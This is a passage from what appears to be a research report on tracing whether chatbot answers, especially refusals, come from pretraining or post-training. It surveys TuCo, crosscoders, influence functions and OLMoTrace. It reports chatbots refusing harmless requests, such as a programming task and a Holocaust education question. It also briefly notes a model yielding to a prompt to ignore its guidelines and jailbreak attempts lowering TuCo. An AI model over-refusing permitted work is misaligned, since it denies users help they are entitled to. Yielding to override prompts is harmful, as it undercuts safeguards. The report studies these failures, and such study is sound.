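These differences are large enough to change the label. Suppose all three finished models refused all 200 requests. By the but-for test, post-training would then be necessary for 2.5% of the Qwen model's refusals, 52.5% of the LLaMA model's and 70.5% of the Ministral model's. All three could refuse the same request in the same words, yet the correct label would be "pretraining" for Qwen, "post-training" for Ministral, and almost equally likely to be either for LLaMA. A developer therefore has to test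 its own base model rather than rely on a general finding about how language models refuse.

A developer also has to choose a prompt, which can matter as much as the choice of model. Pythia, an open model pretrained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only marked the user's and assistant's turns. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat with an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", although in many of those refusals it claimed to be unable to help. A developer could therefore change one introductory sentence and make its post-training look responsible for nearly all refusals or almost none. For a deployed service, the fairest choice is probably to give the base model the same system prompt and documents as the finished model, in a dialogue format that both can follow.

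### Assistant text in the pretraining data

Base models refuse partly because people do. A model that predicts text well should predict that an assistant will turn down a request for help with a crime, and "Sorry, I can't help with that" is presumably a common sentence online. Pythia's 13% refusal rate shows that a model can learn to refuse some requests without being trained on many chatbot transcripts.

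Recent base models are trained on more than ordinary human writing. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, as it had for earlier Qwen models, and used existing Qwen models to generate some of the pretraining text. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to make unsafe output less likely. Any corpus collected from the web since 2022 probably contains ChatGPT conversations that users have posted. If a base model learned to refuse from these conversations, the refusal comes directly from its own pretraining and indirectly from OpenAI's post-training of ChatGPT.

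Some researchers deliberately include refusals in the pretraining corpus. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made from web pages that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful. A language model turned each page into a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. To add variety, the researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. The dialogues closely resemble the material other developers use for SFT, but they are used during pretraining.

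Comparing a base model with a finished one measures only what changed after the checkpoint the developer labeled "base". If a company moved its refusal dialogues from SFT into the pretraining corpus, the resulting refusals could count as "pretraining" instead of "post-training", even though the company's intent was the same. A developer could correct for this by comparing the finished model with a copy saved before it was trained on any such material. This is harder with web text because chatbot transcripts are scattered throughout the corpus. An older model like Pythia avoids the contamination, but it differs from a current product in so many other ways that it can show only what is possible without chatbot text.

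### A denial of consciousness, traced stage by stage

A developer who has more than two versions of a model can tell which part of post-training was responsible for an answer. Šekrst did this for chatbots' statements that they are not conscious. She used a fixed set of forty test items, giving each model the ones that suited it. She tested 66 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of two open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. She then tested OLMo 2 again after SFT, after direct preference training (which uses no reward model), and in its released form, which had also had some RL. She also searched the training data for the stock phrases used in these statements.

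The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, Pythia's corpus of 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining data. It occurs 2,664 times per billion in the SFT dialogues and 4,907 times per billion in the preference data. The preference data figure counts both preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't show that training favored the phrase.

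Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the habit in pretraining, since Dolma includes chatbot transcripts. It didn't. One test item was the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have", with six possible next words. Throughout pretraining on four trillion tokens, the base model strongly preferred "access", in line with what people ordinarily write about not having. SFT made "feelings" almost 200 times as likely:

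| | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" as the next word | 0.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| Answers that speak in the first person as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies it when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

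The last two rows cover ten questions about consciousness, feelings and similar matters, including a few controls. The model learned the vocabulary in SFT, and preference training then halved the remaining claims to have an inner life. The base model's 41.2% is less meaningful than it looks, because the count relied on matching words and "no" is common in any text. The base model could already write as a chatbot that denies being conscious, but it did so mainly when the prompt asked for a story about one. Story prompts produced 74% of the cases where it spoke as an AI.

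Removing the chat template undid much of this. The released model's first-person references to being an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, and its claims to an inner life rose from 8.0% to 32.4%, about the base model's level. Most rows of the table therefore combine the effects of training and the template, since the base model received plain text and the later models received the template. In the "feelings" row, however, every model received the sentence as plain text, so that row is the best evidence in the trace that training, rather than the format, made the difference.

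The later stages also made the denials depend more on how the question was worded. The released model answered that it was conscious in 19 of 25 attempts when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, compared with 3 of 25 after SFT alone. A label would have to apply to a specific answer to a specific prompt, because the model has no fixed position on whether it is conscious that could have come from one stage of training.

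These results come from small models, but the method should carry over to a commercial chatbot if its developer keeps the checkpoints and can search the data. The trace also gives reason not to assume that similar-sounding answers have the same origin. A base model may well refuse a harmful request without being told to, yet rarely introduce itself as an AI language model. So in "As an AI language model, I can't help with that", the refusal and the opening phrase could have different origins.

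### Swapping the data, and telling silence from ignorance

Comparing successive stages of one model doesn't show whether a tendency would have appeared with a different base model. A design called cross-tuning tests this by fine-tuning two base models on each of two datasets. Suppose the first base model refuses 80% of some kind of request after training on one dataset and 75% after training on the other, while the second refuses 30% and 25%. Switching the base model then changes the refusal rate by 50 points, and switching the dataset changes it by 5, so the tendency comes mainly from pretraining. The developer would have to repeat each run with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can also differ. This method is expensive, and it explains a general tendency, not a single answer. A developer could still use the result to choose the default label for a whole class of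 refusals.

A different comparison helps when a model may be declining to answer because it never learned the facts. Suppose a Chinese chatbot will not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Its developer may have trained it to avoid the subject, or the pretraining corpus may have contained too little about the protests for the model to learn about them. The developer could give the base model the opening of an encyclopedia article about the protests, then do the same for less sensitive events of similar prominence, and check whether it continues each article with correct names and dates. If the base model does as well on the protests as on the other events, but the finished model won't discuss them, post-training most likely accounts for the silence. If the base model does badly only on the protests, the gap probably began in the corpus.

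A refusal can hide a gap in the pretraining corpus, because a model trained to avoid a subject may also know little about it. Such a gap isn't necessarily accidental, since somebody may have removed articles on the subject before pretraining.

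## Measuring fine-tuning's contribution inside the network

The comparisons so far use only what each model writes or predicts. A developer can also look at the computation behind an answer and estimate how much of it comes from fine-tuning. The Tuning Contribution (TuCo) does this for one prompt at a time. In a summary for general readers, Nuti and colleagues describe it as a simple percentage for each reply, for example "30% tuning contribution". TuCo appears to be the closest published measure to a provenance label, and a developer could compute it today. But the percentage doesn't mean quite what most readers would assume.

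### How TuCo divides the computation

A language model processes text in a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32. For each token, the network keeps a running state called the residual stream, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an output from the current state and adds it to that state. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's state into probabilities for the next token.

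Since the layers only ever add to the state, the final state equals the starting state plus everything the layers added. TuCo splits those additions in two:

1. Run the finished model on the prompt and store the state that enters each layer.
2. Feed each stored state to the same layer of the base model. The output is the pretraining component for that layer.
3. Subtract this from the output of the finished model's layer. The difference is the fine-tuning component.
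4. Add up each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt only.
5. Compare the sizes of the two totals, where "size" means the sum of the absolute values of all the numbers in the list.

If *P* is the total of the pretraining components and *F* the total of the fine-tuning components, the score is

TuCo = ‖*F*‖ / (‖*P*‖ + ‖*F*‖)

A toy network with two layers and a state of just one number, adapted from an example by Nuti and colleagues, shows the arithmetic:

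| | State entering the layer | Base layer's output | Finished layer's output | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The score is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. But the base model, running by itself, would add 1 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and also finish at 2. Fine-tuning gets a score of 25% even though it changed only the intermediate steps and not the result.

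The score in this example also depends on how contributions are counted. The base layers add 3 here but would add only 2 by themselves. The extra 1 is the second layer's response to a state that fine-tuning had already altered, yet TuCo counts it as pretraining. Fine-tuning's own contributions, +1 and −2, partly cancel. Adding their absolute values instead would give a score of 50%. Nuti and colleagues chose their version so that the two stages' percentages always add up to 100 and don't depend on which layers act first.

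They also prove a bound on how far apart the two models' final states can be:

distance ≤ *L* × *M* × (1 + *B*)^*L* × β / (1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *M* is the largest output a base layer can produce, and *B* limits how strongly a base layer's output reacts to a change in its input. β is the highest value the fine-tuning ratio reaches at any depth, over all the tokens of the prompt. The proof treats fine-tuning as a disturbance at each layer, which every later layer can amplify by a factor of at most 1 + *B*. If the disturbance is small at every layer, the finished model's final output must be close to the base model's.

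This supports reading a very low ratio as "the base model would have done much the same", but a high ratio doesn't imply a different answer. The guarantee is also loose, because with 32 layers and *B* equal to 1, the amplification factor alone is about 4.3 billion. And it applies to β, whereas TuCo uses only the totals after the last layer, at one token. In the toy example, if a second layer exactly undid the first, TuCo would be zero even though β would not.

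### What the tests establish

Nuti and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They first compared TuCo on excerpts of web text, which resemble pretraining data, and on chat prompts, which resemble fine-tuning data. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen chat prompt gets a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC was between 0.89 and 1.0 for eight of the models and 0.63 for the ninth, Zephyr Gemma.

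In most models, the score responds to whether a text resembles fine-tuning data. That is a sensible check, but nearly everything a deployed chatbot receives looks like a chat. A provenance label therefore has to distinguish one chat answer from another, which is harder than distinguishing chats from web pages.

In a second test, Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer and asked the models yes-or-no questions about 23 traits and beliefs. At 1.25, Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. When they chose the factor on one set of questions and applied it to others, they could raise agreement by an average of 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points or lower it by 2.8 to 25.2, depending on the model. The component that TuCo measures therefore affects a model's answers. Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards tend to lower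 the TuCo score, and successful attempts tend to lower it more.

The rescaling may be more useful for a label than the score. A factor of 1 gives the finished model and a factor of 0 gives the base model, so a developer could lower the factor gradually and note when a refusal disappears. Some refusals would probably persist until the factor was quite low. At 0.75, Llama 2 7B still declined to endorse the statement that a country must have strict immigration policies, saying that it was "just an AI" without personal opinions. Nuti and colleagues did not go below 0.75, and a network with its fine-tuning scaled down by half might not behave like either model.

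### Why the percentage would mislead

TuCo measures fine-tuning's contribution at the last token of the prompt, where the network chooses the first word of its answer. That works for a short refusal, whose opening largely settles the rest, but not for the reply about a medicine, where the dose and the advice to see a doctor come later and may have different origins. A reasoning model may also decide to decline only after a long chain of working, which the score would miss. A developer could recompute the score at every token, but would then face the same problem as with token probabilities.

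The score also varies with language. Nuti and colleagues gave several models the same requests in five languages. The table shows how often a request in English, Japanese or Hungarian scored higher than one in Swahili or Malayalam, again as an AUC:

| | English | Japanese | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
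| Zephyr Gemma | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In Llama 2 13B, languages with more text on the web had higher scores, with English highest. In Gemma 7B, however, Japanese requests usually scored below Swahili and Malayalam ones. If a service applied one cut-off to everyone, two users who asked the same thing in different languages could get the same refusal but see different labels. Separate cut-offs for each language might help, but someone would have to calibrate them for every new model.

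The biggest problem is the one noted earlier: a high score doesn't mean that the answer would have been different. Nuti and colleagues illustrate this with a second measure, OutputCo, which ignores the route and compares only where the two models end up:

OutputCo = ‖finished − base‖ / (‖base‖ + ‖finished − base‖)

"Finished" and "base" stand for the two models' final states. In the toy example, OutputCo is zero. The two measures also disagreed in a real model, Llama 2 7B. The prompts listed questions beginning "Could you tell me", each answered "No", and ended by asking whether it would rain that day. As the list grew, the model soon settled on "No", and OutputCo fell at first while TuCo rose. Nuti and colleagues interpret the rise as more activity in the circuits that fine-tuning created, which a researcher might reasonably want to measure. But TuCo moved in the wrong direction for someone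 who wants to know whether the answer would have been different without post-training.

OutputCo is closer to the but-for reading, but the models can give different answers even when their final states differ only slightly. Comparing the answers directly is still a better basis for a but-for label than either measure.

It is also unclear what number would justify the word "mainly". The obvious cut-off, 50%, would label almost everything "pretraining", including refusals, if the 8% and 30% that Nuti and colleagues use as illustrations are typical. A developer could instead report whether an answer's score is high or low compared with other answers from the same model in the same language. This would be easier to defend but harder for users to understand.

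The summary for general readers is also confusing because it describes the split as internet data against instruction data. TuCo compares two sets of parameters on one input and doesn't examine the training data, so it can't show which examples taught a behaviour. It also doesn't measure the system prompt's effect separately. Both models receive the deployer's instructions, and the score includes fine-tuning's effect on how the model responds to them. The news app's maker would see one percentage and wouldn't learn whether rewording the instructions would help.

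On the other hand, the method works for any kind of fine-tuning, including RL, where there may be no example to cite. The formula also doesn't require the earlier model to be the base model, so a developer that had saved a copy after SFT could use that copy instead to measure what the later stages added.

### The cost of running two models

Computing TuCo takes about as much work as running the text through a model twice. The finished model has to process the prompt anyway, so the extra work is one pass through the base model's layers. This would nearly double the computation for the news app, because the input is a whole article and the output is a single sentence. With an article of 1,500 tokens and a refusal of 30, the two models together would process about 3,030 tokens instead of 1,530. Response time would probably increase by a smaller proportion, because a model processes prompt tokens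 much faster than it generates answer tokens.

The service must also keep a second set of parameters in memory. At two bytes per parameter, that is 26 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model, and far more for a commercial one. Nuti and colleagues intend TuCo for research, so they do not regard the overhead as a problem. For a live product, it would make sense to compute TuCo only for refusals, or only when a user questions one, provided that the service has stored the exact prompt.

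This measurement requires the base model and access to the finished model's internal states. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have both for their own models, and anyone can download the base and finished versions of an open model such as Llama 3. The maker of the news app has neither for Apple's model, so any percentage would have to come from Apple.

### How changes in different layers depend on each other

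TuCo evaluates each layer of the finished model on the internal state that the same model produces, so it can't show whether a change in the later layers would work without the changes in earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests this by cross-patching, which means running part of one model on the internal state of another.

Zhou cuts the network about 60% of the way up and runs all four combinations: earlier layers from the base or the finished model, followed by later layers from either. The test takes place at the first token where the two models disagree. For each combination, Zhou records how strongly the network favours the finished model's token over the base model's, in logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities). The table shows how much this preference grows when the finished model's later layers replace the base model's:

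| | After the base model's earlier layers | After the finished model's earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose pairs, average | +0.76 | +2.44 |
| OpenMath2 on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 |

In the general-purpose pairs, the later layers have less than a third of their usual effect when they receive the base model's state, because they rely on processing that post-training added in earlier layers. But in OpenMath2, a version of Llama fine-tuned for mathematics, the later layers work just as well on the state of a model without the maths training. TuCo corresponds only to the right-hand column, so it would not show this difference.

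Zhou also ran a controlled experiment with two small models. One copy of each learned to answer in four formats when asked in ordinary language. Another copy learned the same answers, but invented codes such as "DAX" replaced the ordinary requests. The later layers depended more on the earlier ones with the codes, by 5.56 logits in one model and 4.18 in the other, and this dependence was greater with the codes in all six pairs of training runs. Zhou tentatively suggests that a familiar instruction draws on something the base model can already do, while a new code needs new processing before the later layers can act on it.

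If that is right, cross-patching could help distinguish "post-training strengthened something the base model already did" from "post-training taught this". A refusal that still occurs with the base model's earlier state would be a candidate for the first description. Zhou does not claim this much. The measurement concerns one token, and the mixed networks are artificial. Nobody deploys them, and they don't write whole answers in these tests. Zhou also warns against attributing differences between released models to particular training methods, because those models differ in many ways at once.

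### Information the answer does not use

A network's internal states can contain the right information even when its answer doesn't reflect it. *Represented but misread* tested six base models and their post-trained versions on judging whether German texts were written by a person or an AI system. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers were often near chance, and some models ranked the texts the wrong way round.

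Post-training made the answers worse on average. On a scale where 0 is chance and negative values mean a reversed ranking, sensitivity fell by 0.34. In one model, Apertus, sensitivity on textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and hardly moved in the later stages. To find out where the change lay, the study copied internal states from the base model into the SFT model halfway up the network:

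| Apertus on textbook summaries | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| SFT model | −0.04 |
| SFT model with the base model's states for the text | −0.11 |
| SFT model with the base model's states for the question and answer cue | 0.41 |

At that depth, the SFT model still had a usable representation of the text, but it used that representation differently when the question came. In lower layers, the states for the text carried part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

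Several base models were poor at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and post-training corrected their answers. Even before post-training, classifiers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal states whether the statements were true.

Pretraining supplied the information for an answer like this, and post-training changed whether the answer used it, so a useful label would report both contributions rather than name one stage as the main source. The same approach might work for the news app. Apple could train a classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether an article is harmful. If the classifier labeled the Federal Reserve article harmless and the model refused anyway, the fault would lie in how the model turns its internal representation into an answer. This is an analogy, because the study did not test refusals.

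Its results also show how easily that step can go wrong. In a separate training experiment, adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles to 20,000 ordinary conversations improved the authorship judgments on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages. The same examples caused both changes, but a developer who intended the improvement would presumably not have intended the reversal. The copying method also has limits. When the base model received the SFT model's states for the question, its sensitivity fell to −0.42, far below the SFT model's own −0.04. A mixture of two networks can behave like neither, so these experiments are better at locating a change than at dividing it into shares.

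### Naming what post-training added

A developer can't learn from a percentage what fine-tuning contributed. Crosscoders are meant to help identify it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced them as a preliminary research tool. A crosscoder is a small extra network that learns one dictionary of concepts for two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each concept has a direction in each model's internal activity. If its direction in the base model has almost no length, the concept seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

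Some features found only in finished models concern refusal. In principle, a developer could check whether such a feature was active just before a refusal and report what it responds to. A report such as "A feature added by post-training that responds to political controversy was active here" would help the maker of the news app more than a figure like "30%".

But the original training procedure produced false positives, concepts that appeared new in the chat model but weren't, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, an informal account by researchers who used the method. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the original procedure with an alternative on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using a dictionary of 73,728 concepts. According to the informal account, the alternative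 fixes the problem and shows that the chat template's markers matter a great deal to what chat training adds.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a newer version of the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned for a particular narrow behaviour. It found a relevant concept in all ten, and confirmed each concept by strengthening it and observing that the behaviour changed. Three older variants succeeded on six, five and four of the models. The success rate may not carry over to commercial chatbots, because post-training changes them in a great many ways, while each of these models had only one deliberate change.

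*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so a concept in the finished model's part has no direction in the base model by construction. The resulting categories are clean but may be wrong, since the dictionary could in principle learn the same concept twice, once for each model. In early experiments at Anthropic, described in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings, which may make the features most needed for a label the hardest to name.

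### Measuring how far a model is in character

One internal measurement, once set up, needs only the finished model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the activity of the model in its default character. The result is the Assistant axis, the direction mentioned earlier with the persona selection model. An answer's position along this axis indicates how closely the model keeps to its default character, and Lu and colleagues suggest that a service could monitor this in real time. The calculation takes far less computation than a second run through a base model.

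A model's position changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations, requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models towards the Assistant end, harmful answers became much rarer, and some models refused slightly more often.

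The Assistant axis could help a provenance label identify answers in which the model has departed from its trained character. If a chatbot suddenly begins to write like a mystic, "post-training" would be a poor description of the cause, and a reading far from the Assistant end would be evidence against that label. The axis helps much less with an ordinary refusal, which is in character. It also doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, because the direction already exists in base models and a high reading reflects both stages.

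The three models had between 27 and 70 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight direction captures everything about the Assistant, and they suspect that part of the character is in the network's parameters but doesn't show up in its activity.

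## Tracing answers back to training data

Internal measurements can show that fine-tuning affected an answer, but not which training examples led the model to give it. Training-data attribution is meant to identify those examples. If it worked reliably, a developer could label an answer's provenance by whether the examples came from the pretraining corpus or the post-training data. Some methods search for training text that resembles the answer, which is fast enough for a live service. Others estimate how much each training example influenced the answer, which is more relevant to a provenance label but much harder.

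### Why a match is not a cause

GeekWire reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data, searched that data for the sum 36 + 59 and found it several times with its answer, 95. A model trained on this data may have memorised the answer or calculated it, and the match doesn't show which.

Relevant training text can also have surprisingly little effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) estimated that mathematics made up about 5% of one OLMo model's SFT data and 8% of its preference data. The model still solved only 8.5% of the problems on a school maths test, while a comparable Llama model solved 80.6%.

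Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again, which amounts to a but-for test for that example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula for the influence of a training example *z* on an answer *z*′:

influence(*z*, *z*′) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

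L is the loss, here the negative log-probability of the text. The gradient ∇L(*z*) is how much the loss on *z* changes with a small change in each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how the average loss over the training set curves around the final parameters, and its inverse is used to estimate how those parameters would shift if *z* were removed. The score is high if that shift would make the answer less likely.

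The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely reach. The Hessian is also too big to compute, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore approximate it, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites approximations for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Training in several stages adds to the problem, because the formula allows for only one training set and one minimum. Post-training changes the model's parameters to fit the post-training data. A pretraining example affects the answer indirectly, by changing the base model that post-training starts from. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the formula to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. The extended version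 traced facts to their sources better than the single-stage one.

### Accuracy when the right answer is known

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. Then they took the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right and checked whether the influence scores picked out the sentences they had removed.

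The results depended heavily on the kind of knowledge. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples had the right pattern. For facts, the best figure was 35%. For facts learned from Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", influence functions reached 30% at best, while an ordinary keyword search was right every time.

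Some of these misses may not be errors. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the tested facts, and it lost only 261 of them after the supporting sentences were removed. It presumably inferred the others from related text or guessed them correctly. No single document accounts for such a fact, but a provenance label could still be correct because all of the related text is pretraining data.

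*Concept Influence* (2026) points out that the standard formula may also miss the broader trait an answer expresses, because it explains only that particular output. The paper measures influence on the trait instead, and finds that simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity approximate this measure more than ten times as fast.

Real training data has no labels showing which text led to which answer, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes, so researchers have to create cases where the source is known. For *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier used AI models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine chat models on the articles and on variants of them, then asked the models questions that only this text could answer. For each response, an attribution method had to rank the articles by how likely they were to have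 supplied the information.

They also made the task deliberately hard. Some decoys kept an article's topic, names and style but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. Some questions were placed inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. Averaged over models and question types, the best of eleven standard search methods placed a true source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranker trained to distinguish text that supports an answer from text that is only similar did so 52.2% of the time.

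Even the better method missed the source almost half the time, although it searched only thousands of documents rather than billions. A provenance label needs less precision because it only has to identify the right collection, not the exact document. *DataDignity* doesn't test this easier task, since all the planted text came from the same training stage.

### OLMoTrace

The best-known public tool of this kind relies on resemblance. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system in Ai2's public chat service that searches a model's complete training data while the user waits. For OLMo 2 32B, the data breaks down as follows:

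| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Midtraining | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

After the model has answered, OLMoTrace goes through five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, and the system keeps only the longest version of each.
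2. It filters these for rare phrases. It multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the whole conversation, and colours the highlights to match.

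The filter selects for unusual words as well as length. If five tokens each make up 1% of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰. If three tokens each occur once in 100,000 tokens, the product is 10⁻¹⁵, so the system would choose the shorter phrase.

The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted the whole corpus in advance, like the words in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the excerpts took 4.46 seconds on average, which would be acceptable for a label shown at the user's request. The system ran on an ordinary cloud server without graphics processors, though it needed 40 terabytes of fast storage.

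Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it, but readers could easily mistake them for citations.

A provenance label based on the matches should also compare rates rather than counts, because the pretraining data is nearly 2,900 times as large as the post-training data. At the rates Šekrst measured, the phrase "As an AI language model" would occur about 1,100 times in a pretraining corpus of 4 trillion tokens and 1,600 times in 0.6 billion tokens of SFT dialogues. These counts make the two stages look almost equally responsible, although the phrase is nearly 10,000 times as frequent in the dialogues. OLMoTrace's random sample of ten documents is too small for comparing rates.

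Exact matching also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code broke long matches into short fragments shared by many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its reasoning and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a provenance label for a refusal has to explain a decision, and most of the matching text may be in the reasoning.

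The tool works best on a specific and unusual claim. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model wrongly said that its knowledge ended in August 2023. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, Ai2 traced the date to post-training data and used the finding to refine the 32-billion-parameter model. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* likewise attributes the error to examples in the fine-tuning data. The match is persuasive because ordinary web pages rarely state this model's cutoff date, which leaves few other explanations. "Post-training" would be a fair label for the answer, although the developer clearly hadn't intended the model to give it.

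Ai2 extended the tracing to a reasoning model with Olmo 3, released in November 2025. Users can inspect the model's written reasoning and look for the training text behind it, which could help trace refusals that originate in the reasoning before the visible answer begins. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked for a short biography of himself, but none of the matched documents seemed relevant. One match was for the phrase "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the".

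The display doesn't appear to show which training stage each match comes from. The panel in Willison's screenshot labels the results "documents from the training data", and the 2025 paper's description of the interface mentions no stage label. The system searches all three kinds of data, and Liu and colleagues could tell that one step in a maths answer matched a post-training dataset. Adding the stage to each result would probably be easy, but it would show only where a matching phrase came from, and users might well mistake that for the origin of the answer.

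### Trained behaviour in the wrong place

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects many such failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, and GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

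Their explanation is that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The chunks also differ in accidental ways, such as vocabulary or formatting, and the model learns to use these differences as cues. A request that happens to contain one of these cues then triggers the wrong behaviour.

To find the failures, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). The user describes a fault, such as refusing a harmless request. A language model writes several hundred prompts that combine features like "is in Russian" or "is about cars", and a second model scores the responses for the fault. Features from the worst cases then become more likely in the next round. The table shows what percentage of the 75 results from each search had the fault:

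| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Wrongly contradicts the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Ignores distress or other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
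| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because SURF searches for bad cases and keeps the worst. A figure of 100% means that the search was able to fill its list with unjustified refusals, and a low figure may only mean that it searched poorly. The failures were repeatable, though. When Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts and ran each version 100 times, the failure rate was usually in the tens of percent.

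Since the commercial models' training data is private, nobody outside the companies can confirm that these failures came from post-training. Murray and colleagues therefore did the tracing on Tülu 3, Ai2's openly documented post-training of a Llama model. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), first has a language model list ten features of the request and ten of the response in every SFT example. It then identifies the feature that makes a given answer bad, retrieves the 1,000 most similar response features from the training data, and counts the features shared by the requests that led to those responses. The suspected trigger is the most frequent of these shared features that also appears in the user's request, if any does.

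Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user merely phrased a request formally. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches came from requests with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

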